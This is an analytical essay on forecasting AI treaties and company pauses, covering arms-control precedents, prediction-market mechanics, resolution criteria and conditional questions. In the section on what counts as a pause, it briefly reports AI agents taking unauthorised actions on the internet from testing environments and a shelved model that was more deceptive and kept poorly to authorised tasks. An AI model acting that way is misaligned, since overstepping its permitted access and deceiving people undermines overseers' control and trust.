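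The biological weapons protocol would have added inspections to the 1972 convention. According to the U.S. Department of State, government experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and agreed on a report about possible ways to check compliance. Negotiations began in 1995, after revelations about secret Soviet and Iraqi programmes had made the need for inspections obvious. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that delegates still disagreed in early 2001 about export controls and the scope of visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the talks collapsed.

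The table marks four signals in all eight cases. "Restraint" means a major state limited itself before the agreement. "Hard issue dropped" means negotiators gave up a demand that was blocking them, or went ahead without the states that objected.

| Case | Expert talks | Restraint | Shock | Hard issue dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
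| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fissile material cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Biological weapons protocol | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Successes with the signal | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Failures with the signal | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
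| Rough likelihood ratio | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | About 9 |

Experts held talks in every case in the table, whether or not an agreement followed, so the talks have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence in these cases that an agreement will follow. They may still be necessary, because if every serious negotiation needs experts, successes and failures will both have them. The table can't show whether a negotiation without experts would fail, because it doesn't contain one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) urges researchers to take a leading part, which could be good advice even if their involvement doesn't predict an agreement.

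Restraint by a major state doubles the odds of an agreement, which would raise a 5% forecast to 9.5%. Shocks slightly lower the odds, but this probably reflects the choice of cases. In 1968, thousands of sheep died near a US Army proving ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, while the US government was rethinking these weapons. Counting that as a shock for the Biological Weapons Convention brings the ratio for shocks to 1, which would leave a forecast unchanged.

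The 9 in the last column deserves the most suspicion. No failure has the signal, so plain division would require dividing by zero. The table instead adds half a case to each count, a common fix, which gives (4.5/5) ÷ (0.5/5). The entries are also debatable. Montreal gets a "yes" because negotiators settled for halving production when American regulators and environmental groups wanted a phaseout. The Comprehensive Test Ban gets a "no" although its supporters got around India's veto, and changing that entry to "yes" would reduce the ratio to 4 by plain division. Worse, hindsight makes it easy to tell which demand was the hard one. In 1963 Khrushchev dropped it less than five weeks before the signing, so even a real signal of this kind may come too late to help.

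### How little eight cases can show

If restraint had nothing to do with success, a pattern as favourable as the one in the table would still appear by chance about 21% of the time. Six of the eight cases had restraint, and of the 28 ways to pick six cases, 6 include all four successes.

The result also depends on what counts as success. The Comprehensive Test Ban has been signed but has not entered into force, so it counts as a success if a forecasting question requires only signature. Restraint would then have been present in all 5 successes and 1 of the 3 failures, and this reclassification alone would raise its likelihood ratio from 2 to 3.

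Looking only at successes would make every one of these signals seem stronger than it is. Expert talks preceded all four treaties, for example, so a forecaster who ignored the failures might mistake a new scientific panel for a major step forward. Adding four failures doesn't remove this bias, because all four are famous and got as far as formal proposals. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states usually compete in military technology without any arms control. They also mention cases of restraint without an agreement, such as the American and Soviet decisions not to pursue neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. Adding those two as cases where no treaty followed lowers the ratio for restraint to 1.5. Adding the many weapons that nobody restrained or tried to ban would raise it again, perhaps by a lot, but no one has a complete list of them.

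These cases were chosen to include four successes and four failures, so their 50% success rate is not a base rate.

### What scholars say made agreements possible

Scharre and Lamberth look for the causes of successful arms control rather than the signals that precede it, using cases that range from ancient bans on poison to modern bans on cluster munitions. They count an agreement as successful only if it restrained what states did. They argue that success depends on whether states want the limit and can make it work.

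Whether states want to limit a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons are decisive. States can be more willing to accept a ban when a substitute exists. The ban on lasers that blind people permanently allows "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily, so armies lost little by accepting it.

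For a limit to work, states need a clear line, the practical ability to stay within it, a way to see whether others are complying, and preferably few parties. Early twentieth-century rules allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others, and they collapsed in wartime. Complicated rules lasted longer in the American–Soviet missile treaties, which had only two parties and applied in peacetime. Legal status seems to have made little or no difference. Fear of retaliation in kind mattered much more. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also stresses clear lines and reciprocity, and warns that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors have the technology.

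Scharre and Lamberth think a general ban on military AI is infeasible because "AI" is much harder to define than "gas". A cap on training compute does better by their criteria because it is a number, it would apply in peacetime, and two countries have most of the relevant hardware. The difficulty is that states may not want it, since both countries expect advanced AI to be extremely valuable.

A treaty can also set a clear limit that fails to cover everything it needs to. The Hague declarations of 1899 prohibited projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. A compute cap has a similar weakness because, as Finke points out, better algorithms and training data would keep improving models below the cap.

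These criteria are more useful than the signals in the table because they suggest why a signal might matter, but they have a similar flaw. Scholars often judge a weapon's military value already knowing whether states gave it up. Their judgments would be more convincing if they rated weapons before the negotiations ended and then checked those ratings against the results.

### Do nuclear analogies fit AI?

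Much of the evidence above comes from nuclear arms control, partly because most experience of checking compliance comes from that field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other areas of arms control since the Second World War.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. They also argue that AI changes faster than institutions can respond and that no event has yet created a shared view of its dangers, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

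The dispute over verification is about what inspectors would try to check. If they had to examine software, past nuclear inspections would give little reason for confidence. Baker argues that they could focus on chips, which are physical objects, and that this could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided governments prepare the methods in advance. But unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation to detect. Someone who steals a trained model can also copy it, and hardware controls may then come too late.

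Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds. It gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, helps them avoid failed approaches, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. That seems right, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because they can apply a likelihood ratio from the test ban to AI only if the two cases are alike.

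A narrower comparison may be more reliable. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. On this view, an offer from the leading country to freeze AI while it is ahead is weak evidence that an agreement is coming, and signs that both governments feel endangered by the same systems would be much stronger evidence.

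Finke suggests comparing AI to nuclear and biological weapons in its potential for catastrophe, and to environmental problems in the economic benefits that a limit would sacrifice. This makes the Montreal Protocol relevant too, but its economics were unusually favorable. Reagan's advisers estimated its benefits at about 100 times its costs, and DuPont expected to have substitutes for CFCs on sale in roughly five years. An AI company asked to accept a cap on training has no comparable substitute to sell.

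## Treaty and pause questions on forecasting platforms, and how they are settled

Several websites publish running probabilities that states will sign an AI treaty or that an AI company will pause its research. A forecaster can look these up without having to reason from precedents such as the ozone and nuclear test treaties. But most of the questions have very few participants, and many are worded so loosely that very different outcomes could count as a "yes".

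### How each platform produces a number

Metaculus is a forecasting site with no betting. Users enter probabilities, and the site shows their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Once a yes-or-no question has an answer, Metaculus gives each forecaster a baseline score of 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A fifty-fifty forecast scores 0 and perfect confidence in the right answer scores 100. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether the two countries will be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, with a separate row for each deadline. The community scored 98.2 on the 2025 row, which corresponds to an average forecast of about 1% for yes. Almost anyone could have made that prediction, so the score is no evidence that the same people are right about 2030.

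Manifold runs on play money called mana. A Yes share pays one mana if the answer is yes. A program called an automated market maker always offers Yes shares for sale and raises the price as people buy. Whoever writes the question sets the opening price and usually decides the answer. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed a 25% chance that the US and Chinese governments would commit to a common safety test by the end of 2027, but this was only the opening price because nobody had traded. The automated system that wrote the question had estimated 7%.

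Traders bet real money on Kalshi, an American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency. Contracts pay $1 if the answer is yes, and traders post offers to buy and sell them. The published probability is usually the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, according to a study of both exchanges (Asterisk, 2026). On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, for example, Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85 cents for one range of valuations. Buying No at 85 cents is the same as selling Yes at 15, so the page showed 18%. Nobody could trade at 18 cents, and the prices only place the market's estimate between 15% and 21%.

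The table below lists questions about AI treaties and pauses. The two US–China figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, and the figure on autonomous weapons comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021). Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* concerns a halt to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). The Kalshi price comes from ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), and the Polymarket price from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

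| Question | Platform | Yes | Date of figure | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and China sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030 | Metaculus | 26% | August 2025 | 26 forecasters |
| US and China are both party to one by 2030 | Metaculus | 16% | August 2025 | 22 forecasters |
| US signs a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 | Metaculus | 5% | October 2025 | 48 forecasters |
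| International moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | Manifold | 23% | Undated | 9 traders |
| US and China commit to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027 | Manifold | 25% | 2026 | No traders |
| A major technology company announces a safety pause before 2027 | Manifold | 25% | Undated | 3 traders |
| One of four AI labs pauses research for safety before 2027 | Kalshi, via ClearMarket | 10% | 3 June 2026 | About $5,000 traded |
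| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | Polymarket, via 24/7 Wall St. | 40% | 10 October 2026 | Not stated |

The Metaculus figures predate the US–China dialogue of September 2026, so they are not current forecasts. They also vary widely with the subject of the question. Forecasters gave a 5% chance to the United States signing one particular kind of weapons treaty, but 26% to the United States and China both signing an agreement to control or monitor AI development. American opposition to a weapons ban probably explains part of the difference. The second question is also broader, since dozens of possible texts could satisfy it.

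### "Signed" and "party to"

The two US–China questions differ mainly in that one is about whether the two countries will have signed a treaty, and the other is about whether both will be party to one, which usually also requires ratification. The late-2024 values come from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*.

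| Deadline | Signed, late 2024 | Party, late 2024 | Signed, August 2025 | Party, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 35% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| 2035 | 58% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| 2040 | 70% | 37% | 50% | – |

The titles also word the deadlines differently, though the deadlines appear to be the same. The signed question's title uses "before the following years" and the party question's uses "in the following years", which could make the party question's deadlines up to 12 months later. However, Metaculus settled the 2025 row of the party question on 1 January 2025.

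The party figure should be lower than the signing figure, because ratification comes after signing and can fail. As a rough calculation, suppose ratification by both countries takes two years and fails a quarter of the time, and a signing before 2030 is equally likely in each of the five years. Then 21 of the 35 percentage points come early enough for ratification by 2030, and three-quarters of 21 is about 16. Metaculus had 20%, so the difference in wording can easily explain the whole gap in that row.

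The 2040 row fits less well, since the same assumptions give 49% for party and Metaculus had 37%. A later deadline leaves governments more time to ratify, so the party figure should move closer to the signed figure, but it stayed at slightly over half the signed figure in every late-2024 row. It seems more likely that two groups of people answered the two questions without comparing them than that forecasters held one consistent view, though one person could consistently give all these figures by expecting about half of such treaties to bind both countries almost at once and the US Senate to block the rest permanently.

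Both groups were small. Metaculus recorded 19 forecasters on the signed question around January 2025 and 26 by August. Only 11 answered a conditional version, which Metaculus tied to a ban or forced sale of TikTok. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess), the difference between the medians of 26 and 22 independent forecasters has a standard error of about 7 points. The 10-point gap in August 2025 could then easily have arisen by chance, even if the wording had no effect.

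The forecast probability that a treaty will be signed fell from 35% to 26%, which is similarly hard to interpret. Under the constant-chance model, eight months without a treaty would lower it to about 31%. The other five points could reflect news about American policy, or the views of the seven people who joined.

The wording explains why the party figure should be lower and could explain the full gap for 2030, but there are too few forecasters to tell how much of the gap it caused.

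### What counts as a pause

These markets also cover companies, since a pause by one company might come before rules that bind all of them. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* sets out the terms of the best-known pause market, which pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons.

Even a lab that stopped a single experiment for a week over a safety problem would meet this criterion. The 10% price in June 2026 therefore doesn't show whether traders thought even a minor pause was unlikely or had read the headline and imagined a company halting its research altogether.

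Within three months, two of the four labs had done roughly what the contract describes. OpenAI paused work in August after concluding that it could pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International Business Times, 2026). By 1 September, Anthropic had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, after its AI agents took unauthorised action on the internet from testing environments (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

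By the contract's plain wording, someone who bought Yes at 10 cents in June should have received a dollar, though it is unclear whether Kalshi has paid out. A Yes outcome is a good reason not to describe the June price as a 10% chance of an industry-wide pause. It doesn't prove that 10% was a bad forecast, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

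The model was clearly shelved for safety reasons, but Kalshi's terms cover development, training and research, and don't mention releases. A Yes holder could argue that release is the last stage of development, and that a company has stopped developing any model it abandons. A No holder could point out that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its research evidently continued. The No side has the better argument, because a company can withhold a finished model without pausing any work. The shelving probably wouldn't count on its own, although Kalshi's staff could defend the opposite decision.

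Another borderline case arose on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) specifies that the delay applies to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and lasts until at least January. The contract was apparently written without considering whether a company can pause training it hasn't started.

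Other platforms would settle these cases differently. A small Manifold market explicitly counts delayed product releases if the company names safety as the primary reason. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which copies a Metaculus question, required a company to pause all runs above a certain size before 2026. It stood at 12% with 57 traders in one snapshot and at 4% with 59 in another. On Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a pause means that frontier companies agree with each other to stop advancing capabilities for at least a month. The table applies each definition to the events of 2026 and ignores the deadlines.

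| Event | Kalshi: any training, development or research | Manifold: includes delayed releases | Metaculus copy: all runs above a certain size | Manifold: agreement between companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work, August–September | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably not | Probably | No | No |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | Arguable | Yes | No | No |

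The last column is the closest to an international limit because it requires rivals to hold back together. Nothing in 2026 met that requirement. A headline about "the odds of an AI pause" could refer to any of the four columns.

The 40% price on Polymarket in October also can't be interpreted without a rule for what counts as a new pause, because Anthropic had already halted some training about six weeks earlier. 24/7 Wall St. published the price without such a rule and called the probability too high for investors to ignore.

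### Writing resolution criteria

Most of these ambiguities arise because the question writer left something unspecified. Treaty questions need particular care because diplomats often choose vague language on purpose.

The Manifold list for 2026 defines an AI treaty as a legally binding agreement that at least three countries have signed. Its creator gave this definition after a trader asked whether a deal between any two states would count. The definition usefully excludes summit declarations, but it also excludes a binding treaty between only the United States and China, which could be the most important AI agreement so far. If particular states matter, the question should name them.

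The Manifold moratorium question names the major powers, but it can resolve yes in two ways. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain could all adopt a moratorium, or a smaller coalition could adopt one and commit to enforcing it against everyone else. The 23% probability therefore covers outcomes as different as a global agreement and an American-led bloc threatening China, so it isn't much use to someone who cares which of them happens.

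**Legal status.** The question writer should specify whether the agreement must be binding under international law and what would prove it, such as a clause in the text or a statement from both governments. A coordinated set of national policies also counts in the moratorium question. This is reasonable because parallel domestic laws could stop the same training runs, but it means that the question's probability is not the probability of a treaty.

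**Subject.** The phrase "controls or monitors AI development" might cover an agreement that caps training compute or one that only requires reports of training accidents. A question is clearer if it says what the agreement must restrict and lists related subjects that don't count, such as export controls and weapons.

Signature, ratification and entry into force each need a separate question. Readers can then see how much of a low forecast comes from doubt that negotiations will succeed and how much from doubt that the US Senate will approve the treaty.

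Kalshi's full terms list the four labs and The New York Times as sources for the pause market, while the short rules on ClearMarket list only the newspaper. A pause that a lab announced on its website but the Times did not report would count under the full terms and perhaps not under the short rules. The Manifold benchmark question is more careful. It names the websites of the White House, the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry and the State Council, but leaves out the Chinese commerce ministry and the US Treasury, which both had leading roles in the first session of the AI dialogue. The question still works because it has a sensible fallback that lets reports by two major news agencies settle a dispute.

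A question's **deadline** needs a time zone and a rule for events that become public late. A question that closed at midnight after the Shenzhen meeting would have been hard to settle, because Bessent did not describe the understanding on military AI until the next day.

A question that follows these rules might read:

> Will the United States and China both sign an agreement that limits which AI models developers may train, by computing power or capability? The agreement must bind both countries under international law, and both must sign it after 1 January 2027 and before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2031. Other states may join. Agreements that cover only weapons, exports or the reporting of incidents do not count. Either government, or the United Nations, must publish the text within 30 days after the deadline. If the text leaves its legal status unclear, the answer is no unless both governments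 state that it is binding.

### Three definitions and four real events

It's worth testing a draft against events that have already happened before anyone forecasts on it. Here are three drafts:

- Loose: two or more governments announce an agreement on AI.
- Legal: three or more states sign a legally binding agreement centred on AI.
- Strict: the model question above.

One of the test events is a November 2026 accord on AI supply chains. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that nine governments, including the United States, agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. A caption in the article calls the text a declaration, which suggests that it isn't binding. The other three events are the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Shenzhen understanding and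 the UN mandate for talks on autonomous weapons. The table again doesn't take dates into account.

| Event | Loose | Legal | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | Probably | No | No |
| Supply-chain accord | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Autonomous weapons mandate | Arguable | No | No |

Under the loose draft, every case either resolves yes or is open to dispute. Shenzhen only "probably" counts, because the announcement came from one American official. The mandate is arguable because governments did reach an agreement, but only to keep talking. The worst result is the clear yes for the supply-chain accord, which is partly directed against China and could make a joint limit on frontier AI harder to reach.

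Only one treaty, the binding one, meets the legal draft's criteria. States began signing that convention in 2024, so the draft would be a poor question today because the answer would already be yes. If the question counted only new agreements, the answer would be uncertain again, but another treaty that doesn't limit capabilities could still resolve it as yes.

Only the strict draft correctly gives "no" for all four events, but it may keep doing so for years while smaller but real steps take place. A forecaster who wants to learn something before 2031 should also ask separate questions about those steps, such as whether the two governments will publish a list of AI incidents that they must report to each other.

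### Who decides the unclear cases

Even careful wording leaves some cases open, and platforms differ widely in who decides them. On Polymarket, holders of a crypto token vote on disputed outcomes. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but a Polymarket contract on which traders had bet $345 million required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Anonymous token holders had to decide the outcome, and nine of them controlled half the voting power, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. AI agreements are just as likely to be interim, and a large enough bet on a treaty would give voters a motive to favour the side they had bet on.

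Kalshi's staff decide its cases, and the contract lets them start a review at the exchange's sole discretion. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides. They can make mistakes even on facts that are easier to check than a treaty would be. The creator of the 2026 list once mistook a paid ChatGPT account for a free one, and so thought that an older model was still available to free users. Traders caught the mistake, and the creator corrected it.

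A small panel of judges is better for treaty questions. The question's author should choose three or five people before forecasting opens, including someone who knows treaty law, and none of them should hold a position in the market. They should vote by a fixed date after the deadline and publish their reasons. They should also rule in advance on a few test cases like the four above, so that forecasters know how they read the criteria.

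If a question depends only on whether a panel judges an agreement "meaningful", people end up forecasting the judges' opinions. The written rules should therefore cover the ordinary cases and include a default answer for when evidence is missing, so that the panel decides only the remaining cases.

### Thin markets, long waits and prices near zero

Kalshi's pause market had a total trading volume of $5,019 by 3 June 2026, including $4 from the previous 24 hours. Kalshi as a whole traded about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). At that rate, the exchange handles $5,019 in about a third of a second.

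So little money is involved that one person can set the price. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed the same market at 13% in early June, and a single small trade could account for the difference from 10%. The rules listed there bar employees of the source organisations, which include the labs, and anyone with material non-public information. This reasonably protects against insiders profiting from a pause they helped to arrange, but it also excludes the people most likely to know that a pause is coming.

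An Asterisk study of Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026 found that higher trading volume went with greater accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Treaty markets are long, so low volume should worry us more there. The median market on geopolitical and other risks had $82,000 of trading, about 16 times the pause market's total. Kalshi's early markets on Covid cases and vaccinations averaged $8,000, which the study calls too low to be credible. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold, which they then did. The study's writer runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with these markets, but others can easily check the volume figures.

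Long deadlines also distort prices, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Suppose a contract asks about a treaty by the end of 2030, four years away, and a well-informed trader is sure that the true chance is 1%. Safe bonds pay 4% a year. A No share will be worth 99 cents on average in four years, or about 85 cents today. If Yes trades at 12%, No costs 88 cents, and the trader does better by buying bonds. The same trader wouldn't pay even one cent for Yes. This trader therefore has no reason to correct any price between about 1% and 15%. An exchange can narrow that range by paying interest on money in open positions or by offering shorter contracts. With one year to go, the upper end falls to about 5%.

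Very small probabilities are hard to measure on these platforms, even when a question settles soon. Kalshi's pause contract trades in steps of one cent, so traders can't post a price that implies a 0.3% chance. Polymarket allows finer steps, but the possible profit can be tiny. On its Anthropic valuation page, a No share on the highest range cost 99.8 cents, so a buyer could make at most 0.2 cents per share before any fees. Few people will research a treaty for so small a profit. Metaculus pays no money, but its scoring also gives forecasters little reason to distinguish between very small probabilities. If no treaty comes, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores only about 1.3 points more than one who said 1%.

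Forecasting platforms can't reliably measure a tenfold difference between two small probabilities. A price of 3% on a thinly traded, long-dated treaty contract is good evidence that traders don't expect a treaty, but the true chance could well be 0.3%. That difference could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare for negotiations.

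## Questions that link incidents or capabilities to agreements

Many people expect states to limit AI only after something frightens them. A question that asks only whether states will sign a treaty can't test this belief, because a forecast of 7% could reflect slow diplomatic progress or the small chance of a disaster that forces a deal. A conditional question, which is scored only if some other event happens, can separate these explanations.

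### Two branches, one annulled

Forecasting sites usually publish conditional questions in pairs. For example, forecasters might estimate the probability of a US–China treaty limiting AI by the end of 2030, in one question assuming that a major AI incident happens by the end of 2028 and in the other assuming that none does. Once it is clear which assumption was wrong, the site annuls that question, meaning it doesn't score the forecasts and returns any bets. The other continues as an ordinary question with the same end-of-2030 deadline.

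Say forecasters give the incident a 30% chance, and the treaty a 15% chance if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a treaty is then:

(0.30 × 0.15) + (0.70 × 0.04) = 0.045 + 0.028 = 0.073, or 7.3%

Readers can check the figures against one another. If an ordinary market on the same treaty stood at 12%, at least one of them would be wrong, because 12% would require a 73% chance of an incident.

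Two forecasters can both give a treaty a 7.3% chance but disagree about how an incident would affect it. The second forecaster might give an incident a 10% chance and expect it to set the two governments blaming each other, and so put the chance of a treaty at 1% after an incident and 8% otherwise. That also comes to 7.3%, but after an incident the first forecaster's estimate would double and the second's would fall to 1%. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes this use of conditional questions, in which people answer many of them about the same outcome and then compare which conditions matter to each person.

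### Why the gap between branches is not the effect of the incident

Even if a treaty is 11 percentage points more likely when an incident has been publicly confirmed, the incident itself might add nothing to the chance of a treaty. Governments that are open to deals are more likely to sign one, and they are also readier to admit that something has gone wrong, so they confirm more incidents.

| Governments | Confirmed incident | No confirmed incident |
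| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to deals | 225 futures, 45 treaties (20%) | 140 futures, 28 treaties (20%) |
| Closed to deals | 75 futures, no treaties | 560 futures, no treaties |
| All | 300 futures, 45 treaties (15%) | 700 futures, 28 treaties (4%) |

The bottom row has the same 15% and 4% as before, but the incident does not change the chance of an agreement under either kind of government. The two figures differ only because governments are open to deals in 75% of the futures with a confirmed incident and in 20% of those without.

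A third factor can also hide a real effect. Suppose the two countries have an even chance of racing each other. If they race, they cut corners and have a 50% chance of an incident, and the chance of a treaty is 2% without an incident and 6% with one. If they don't race, the chance of an incident is 10%, and the chance of a treaty is 10% without one and 14% with one. An incident adds four percentage points to the chance of a treaty in both cases, but the overall chance is 7.3% with an incident and 7.1% without one, because most incidents happen during a race, when a treaty is less likely.

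Someone who reads about a confirmed incident and wants an up-to-date forecast should use the 15%, even if the incident itself has no effect, because its confirmation is evidence about the governments. But a foreign ministry deciding whether to publicise an incident in the hope of winning a treaty needs to know the causal effect, which the two branches can't show.

### Drawing lots and adding conditions

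Designers of decision markets have proposed randomising some decisions. A government might let a lottery make one decision in twenty, and the market would annul all bets on the others. Because the lottery is unrelated to whether the government is open to deals, any remaining gap between the forecasts for each choice should reflect the effect of the decision itself. However, annulling 95% of bets would leave traders with little reason to research them. Nobody can assign a major AI incident by lottery either, and no government would choose a treaty that way, but a lottery could decide smaller things, such as which ten of twenty foreign ministries get an early briefing about an incident.

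Another remedy is to condition on more facts. If forecasters answered separately for open and closed governments, they would arrive at the 20% and 0% in the table, and the false effect would disappear. But nobody can observe openness directly, so the question would need a proxy, such as whether the US–China AI dialogue had met in the previous six months. Each extra yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of combinations to forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked forecasters about all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no questions, a task so laborious that they gave it only to their most committed group. Ten facts would produce 1,024 combinations, and the forecasts for all but one would be annulled.

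Any extra facts that a question conditions on should be ones that forecasters can check before the incident. Conditioning on whether the leaders held an emergency summit after the incident, for example, would hide any effect the incident had on the chance of an agreement by prompting that summit.

### TikTok, computing limits and two small crowds

The 11 forecasters on Metaculus's TikTok pair put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned the app or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did neither. The condition resolved yes, so Metaculus annulled the 5% branch, and the treaty question resolved no.

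A ban could worsen relations, but governments are also more likely to impose one when relations are already bad, so the gap doesn't show that forecasters thought a ban would make a treaty less likely. The result is consistent with the 1% forecast but is no evidence about the 5% forecast. Checking whether forecasters get such gaps right would take dozens of similar pairs of forecasts.

Forecasters also have little reason to think hard about a branch that will probably never count. On Metaculus' separate question about the condition, *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale*, 107 forecasters ended at 99%. At that point, someone who believed a treaty had a 1% chance without a ban but carelessly entered 5% would expect to lose about 3.6 points if the branch counted, but only 0.04 points after allowing for the 99% chance of annulment. The crowd scored only 8.0 out of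 a possible 100 on the condition, which suggests that it was much less certain earlier, so early answers to the pair may have been more careful. The same problem would affect a question about a rare AI disaster, because forecasters would have the least reason to work on the disaster branch, which matters most.

In another Metaculus pair, 12 forecasters estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted computing capacity before 2026. They put the date at July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them. The condition resolved no, so Metaculus annulled the question that assumed restrictions. The 15-month gap suggests that forecasters expected restrictions to slow AI down, although they could also have expected restrictions mainly in futures where progress was slow anyway. Both questions are about capability given policy. Someone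 forecasting treaties would learn more from the reverse question of whether governments will restrict computing capacity once AI can develop AI software.

In 2026 Metaculus also gave a 9% chance to a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029. It is unknown how much of that chance depends on an incident. If forecasters assumed a 30% chance of an incident and a 4% chance of an agreement without one, the 9% forecast would imply about a 21% chance of an agreement after an incident.

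### Conditional trees and informative questions

A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events, each of which changes the probability of one final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, used such trees to find out which questions about AI are worth asking. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability if they did.

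The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these responses and other quick ratings to choose 13 questions for a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question.

They scored each question by its value of information, which is how far the answer should move a forecast on average. If *p* is the current probability of the outcome and *q* is the probability after learning the answer, the size of the move is:

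*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The score is the average of *D* over the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is. Dividing it by the score of a perfect question, one that reveals the final outcome, gives a percentage of the maximum. In the invented treaty example, the incident question scores 6.5%. Questions about shocking events score poorly when the events are very unlikely. If the incident had only a 1% chance of happening but still raised the forecast to 15%, the score would be about 0.13%.

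The question that superforecasters rated highest, with a score of 6.34%, was whether by 2050 AI would kill more than a million people without any human in control intending it, and the global response would then be weak. A popular Metaculus question on whether the United States would limit computing capacity before 2050 scored 0.13%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms.

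#### How far to trust the scores

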